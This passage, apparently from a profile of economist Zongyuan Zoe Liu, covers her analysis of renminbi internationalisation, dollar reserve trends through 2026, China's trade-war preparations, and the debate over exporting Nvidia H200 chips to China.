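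Liu thinks these policies can help the renminbi as a means of payment and, to some extent, for setting prices, but do little to make people want to save in it. Foreign central banks need a large market of renminbi assets that they can buy and sell freely, and China's capital controls restrict this. China also exports more than it imports, so it does not supply the world with renminbi through trade as the United States supplies dollars. Confidence in the Chinese economy matters as well, and the government cannot create that by building payment systems. In a policy brief published in May, Chorzempa and Spielberger (2025) similarly found that China's efforts had partly succeeded but that the renminbi was not a serious contender to be a leading international currency.

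Liu is cautious about new technology, including stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value equal to that of an ordinary currency. In May 2025 Hong Kong passed a law to regulate them. Liu saw that tokens backed by the Hong Kong dollar might increase demand for renminbi assets if Hong Kong could link them to the mainland. But Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so she warned that the tokens could strengthen the US dollar instead. In their 2022 book, she and Papa had been more hopeful that digital currencies would help a coalition escape the dollar.

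### The dollar's position in 2026

IMF figures show a slow decline in the dollar's share of the world's foreign exchange reserves. In the first quarter of 2018, during the period Liu and Papa studied, the dollar's share was 62.48 per cent and the renminbi's was 1.39 per cent (Action Forex, *IMF*). By the second quarter of 2026 the dollar's share had fallen to 56.70 per cent (EconoTimes, *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold*, 2026). The comparison is rough because the 2018 percentages leave out reserves whose currency was not disclosed.

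The dollar's share of reserves can fall without central banks selling dollars. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, explain that the IMF measures all reserves in dollars, so exchange rates affect each currency's share. If a central bank has $60 and euros worth $40, and the euro rises by 10 per cent, the dollar's share drops from 60 to about 58 per cent even though the bank has traded nothing. Total reserves have also grown. If reserves whose currency is undisclosed had the same mix as the rest, central banks held about $7.2 trillion in dollars in early 2018 and $7.5 trillion in mid-2026.

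The renminbi also did not necessarily gain when the dollar's share of reserves fell. The most recent fall came as euro holdings rose, according to Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026). In payments, Liu's charts of SWIFT data up to 2025 show both the dollar and the renminbi gaining share, with the dollar still far ahead. SWIFT's data exclude payments that bypass it, so they may miss some of the business that China most wants to protect.

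Mann (2026), in *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*, reports on a survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds in which more planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them. These plans are not binding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue that governments are moving dollars out of their reserves and into state banks, pension funds and similar investors. A country can therefore reduce its official reserves without giving up the dollar. China's state banks now have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank. Liu had followed a similar movement of money in earlier work on China's sovereign funds.

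## Public commentary and the turn to trade war, chips and AI

Liu's work on the dollar dealt partly with how China could keep trading if the United States cut it off. In her public commentary she asks the same question about minerals, factory goods and, more recently, chips. She writes long essays for *Foreign Affairs* and shorter pieces for *Foreign Policy* and Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion columns to newspapers in many countries. Journalists and podcast hosts often interview her. CFR's archive of her work has 285 entries, and between July and September 2025 CFR listed press appearances in Portuguese, Japanese and Korean as well as English.

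She has also testified to Congress's China commission, the USCC, about state funds in August 2023 and about how China prepares for sanctions in June 2024. In *China's Stockpiling and Mobilization Measures for Competition and Conflict* (2024), she said that the freezing of Russia's reserves had pushed Chinese policymakers to protect their own economy from similar treatment, and that they were also working out how far China relied on the West for industrial inputs and technology. Much of her writing on the trade war a year later starts from this argument.

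Liu's interest in technology goes back to at least 2017. Her 2021 CV lists an article on apps from that year, and others on digital payments and electric-vehicle supply chains from 2018. Payments and supply chains are close to her main subjects, finance and trade, which later led her to chips as well.

### How China prepared for a trade war

By 11 April 2025 the United States had raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China had raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent. In *How China Armed Itself for the Trade War* (2025), published in *Foreign Affairs* later that month, Liu argued that officials in Washington had misread the Chinese economy when they concluded from its weak growth that Xi Jinping would hurry to make a deal. Liu agreed that growth was the slowest in three decades, but the economy was still expanding by about 5 per cent a year officially, or about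 2 per cent by many outside estimates. Xi also cared more about scientific and technological progress than about GDP. And the Party had kept control through the COVID-19 lockdowns, which Liu considered a worse shock than losing American trade would be.

Chinese officials had been preparing since the first trade war, in 2018. They had learned that a friendly meeting with Donald Trump guaranteed nothing, since he had started that trade war soon after a warm state visit to Beijing in 2017. They had also learned from export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. In April 2018 the United States stopped almost all sales of American components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and nearly crippled the company.

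China's defensive measures were meant to reduce its dependence on American customers, suppliers and banks. The government pressed state companies and local officials to strengthen supply chains and find markets abroad, supported small exporters, promoted payments in renminbi and invested more in domestic technology. Liu reported some of the results in *China Can Fight a Trade War*, an October 2025 article for CFR. Direct shipments to the United States were 27 per cent lower than a year earlier, but China's total exports had grown by 8.3 per cent.

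These figures make China look more independent than it is. Liu pointed out that many of the goods now reached America through Southeast Asia and that Chinese exporters had cut their prices to keep American buyers. The United States accounts for about 30 per cent of the world's consumer spending, and she thought no other market could replace it.

On the offensive side, China built up laws and control over minerals. Its Export Control Law and Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law give it a basis for retaliation, and a multinational that obeys American sanctions may now be breaking Chinese law. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for weapons and clean energy equipment. It added five more in October, after Washington extended its restrictions on Chinese companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries.

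In CFR's *The U.S.-China Trade War*, a podcast episode from the same spring, Liu explained why Beijing expected to have the upper hand at first. She put American wholesale inventories at only about forty to fifty days of supply, so shops and factories would start to run short after that if container ships stopped coming from China. The estimate is rough, because importers can stock up before a tariff begins or buy some goods elsewhere.

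Liu did not think China could win a trade war outright, or that its leaders believed it could. Liu wrote that the leaders were willing to risk one that Trump might lose. They also left room to bargain. When American tariffs reached 145 per cent, China kept its own at 125 per cent and announced it would go no higher.

She advised Washington to offer Beijing a dilemma rather than an ultimatum. The United States would accept a deficit in cheap manufactured goods but use tariffs to keep trade in chips and industrial robots roughly balanced, and would lower those tariffs as China bought more American materials. It would also press China's central bank to move some of its recent gold purchases back into US Treasury bonds. Liu estimated that this could bring in $43 billion. That is only about 0.1 per cent of the $36 trillion national debt it was meant to help refinance, so the main benefit would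 be to signal that China was staying with the dollar.

### Why Liu expects a long contest

By the time *China's Long Economic War* appeared in December 2025, Washington and Beijing had agreed to a truce. Liu did not expect it to settle much, because most of what Beijing wanted would take years. In the short term, China wanted American concessions on technology so that it could develop its own chips faster. Over the medium term, it wanted to sell more valuable goods to a wider range of countries and so reduce American leverage. In the long term, it wanted a trading and financial system strong enough to make unilateral American sanctions useless.

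To compare China and the United States, Liu borrowed the "four Cs" that banks use to judge a borrower: capacity, capital, character and collateral. China has enormous capacity, producing about 3.6 million graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, more than four times the American number. It also has plenty of capital, although the renminbi's small international role limits how China can use it. By "character" Liu means how a country behaves abroad, and she finds that China's relationships are mostly transactional and win it few real allies. She interprets collateral as credibility and considers it China's weakest point, since other governments doubt its intentions even where the evidence for their fears is thin.

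The United States has been losing some of its own credibility by quarrelling with its allies, so Liu expects neither country to win decisively. Liu thinks the best likely outcome is a "stabilized confrontation" that stays non-military. The credit analogy is useful for sorting the evidence, but not for judging which country is ahead. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, whereas Liu offers no comparable test and no way to weigh China's factories against its poor reputation.

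### Weak consumption and the bet on AI

The domestic weakness Liu cites most often is that Chinese households spend too little. She wrote in the December essay that the average Chinese family would have to consume 70 per cent more for consumption to make up as large a share of the economy as it does in the United States. For decades the state kept interest on savings low and made it hard to move money abroad, which gave industry cheap finance at households' expense.

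Liu had explained the politics of China's overcapacity in *China's Real Economic Crisis*, an August 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Party leaders see consumption as a distraction that could draw resources away from industry. Officials often raise production targets for goods already in surplus, and factories in favoured sectors sell below cost. Exporting the excess annoys other governments. Liu sees the overcapacity as largely a by-product of China's growth model rather than a plot to ruin foreign competitors, but she says Beijing has been unwilling to deal with it.

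The government did take steps to encourage spending in 2025. In *China is winning Trump's trade war*, a Project Syndicate column published that July, Liu described these steps as a way to support strategic sectors such as AI applications and green technology, not as an end in themselves. She expected the leadership to keep investing in advanced manufacturing that uses AI, hoping to avoid a slump in productivity. China's population is shrinking and ageing, so each worker has to support more people. If AI lets factories produce more with fewer workers, the economy can keep growing.

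Liu called this a high-stakes bet with no guaranteed win. Money spent on technology is not available for pensions or health care, and people who expect little help from the state tend to save more. Higher productivity also doesn't create customers, so if Chinese households still buy little, more efficient factories will have even more to sell abroad, where governments are already putting up barriers.

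### The argument over the H200

In the December essay, Liu ranked American technology first among Beijing's short-term wants. On 8 December 2025, a week before the essay came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The next day, CFR published *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, in which three of its experts, Horowitz, McGuire and Liu (2025), criticised the decision for different reasons.

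Liu's main concern was that by relaxing its restrictions, Washington had shown Beijing that it would back down under pressure, so its future threats would carry less weight. The restrictions had already pushed China to become more self-reliant and to build export controls of its own. She also doubted that the sales would make China dependent on Nvidia, because Beijing buys foreign technology to learn how to do without it. She did not expect the sales to repair relations either. Trust had collapsed, she wrote, and even a temporary truce would not end the rivalry.

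Liu did not oppose export controls in general. In *Who Killed the Chinese Economy?*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* debate, she had proposed that the United States and the European Union share a list of restricted companies and coordinate their controls on technology with military uses.

McGuire, CFR's technology specialist, based his case on computing power. The H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China, and better than anything the Chinese company Huawei planned to make for at least two years. Huawei also could not make its weaker chips in large numbers. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would add at least three times as much AI computing power that year as it otherwise could. Chinese developers might then catch up with the leading American laboratories, and Chinese companies could build data centres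 abroad to compete with American ones.

Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow for technology and innovation, worried more about the military uses of AI. He also noted early reports that China might refuse the chips. A refusal would prevent most of the harm that McGuire described, but Liu's point about bargaining would still hold, because Beijing would already have seen Washington give way.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, partly defended the sales. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that the American ban had been achieving exactly what China wanted. It added that the H200 uses a 2022 design, which Nvidia had since replaced with a faster one called Blackwell, so China would be getting good American chips but not the best. McGuire answered this kind of argument by saying that a developer can link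 many weaker chips to train a leading model. Liu also believed that the restrictions had encouraged Chinese self-reliance, but expected Beijing to pursue it with or without H200s.

### What happened to the sales

On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department turned Trump's announcement into a regulation, which McGuire also criticised. The regulation capped exports to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that this would allow about 890,000 chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved nearly that many Nvidia and AMD chips by May, all under licences marked "Approved, not shipped".

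In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing had been blocking imports but then began to grant licences case by case, and in August the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

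Nvidia soon stopped shipping the chips to China again, as its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, about 3 per cent of the three million in McGuire's example.

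Washington was tightening other rules at the same time. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in overseas data centres, and smugglers had been bringing others into China. On 16 November the US government barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they were not allowed to buy, and began requiring licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass three more measures by the end of the year, including one that would restrict sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least eighteen months.

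Horowitz was right that Beijing might reject the chips. Liu was right about its motive, which was to put self-sufficiency ahead of easy access to American hardware. By August Chinese-made chips led the domestic market. She was less accurate about how China would pursue self-sufficiency. Her part of the CFR brief was headed "China Is Happy to Take Advantage of Trump's Open Door", but Beijing limited purchases to far less than Washington would have allowed.

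Her claim that the reversal would weaken later controls is harder to judge. The November rules came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, so Beijing could not count on Washington to keep retreating. But *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, gives fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason the United States may not commit fully to strict controls.

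Events have also fitted Liu's view that a truce would not restore trust, although that was a fairly safe prediction. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments promised "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* and found that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. The White House listed aircraft orders, farm purchases and mineral supplies, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

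The three million chips McGuire mentioned never arrived, but he had offered the number only as a possibility, and his point about computing power still matters. Rhodium estimates that the United States could have twelve times as much computing power as China in 2027, instead of six times, if it withdrew the H200 licences and stopped both smuggling and unauthorised rentals. By 2030 the lead would depend mostly on Chinese factories, and could be seventeen times if they expand slowly or five times if they do well. Even if Washington let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, Rhodium expects a lead of three to five times in 2030. Liu had warned that the H200 decision would help China to compete on "nearly equal footing", but China still looks some way from that in computing power.

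### AI Plus and writing on AI in 2026

China's AI plans go well beyond buying or making chips. In August 2025 the State Council, China's central government, set out its AI Plus policy, which covers almost every industry and runs to 2035. The policy also calls for more data, computing power and trained people, and for a strong open-source sector, in which developers publish their models for others to use.

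Liu had already included AI Plus in her research plans when Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics appointed her a month earlier. The subject suits a scholar of state finance because putting AI in factories and hospitals requires funding.

She does not appear to have published a study of AI Plus yet. Her 2026 articles are about the war in Iran, the Beijing summit and claims that China's economy has overtaken America's, but she appeared in a *New York Times* article that year on China's bet on technology to resist American pressure.

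Liu writes about AI as a matter of trade, industry and national power. Searches have found nothing by her on AI safety or alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and her published work is no basis for saying what she thinks about the dangers of the technology itself.
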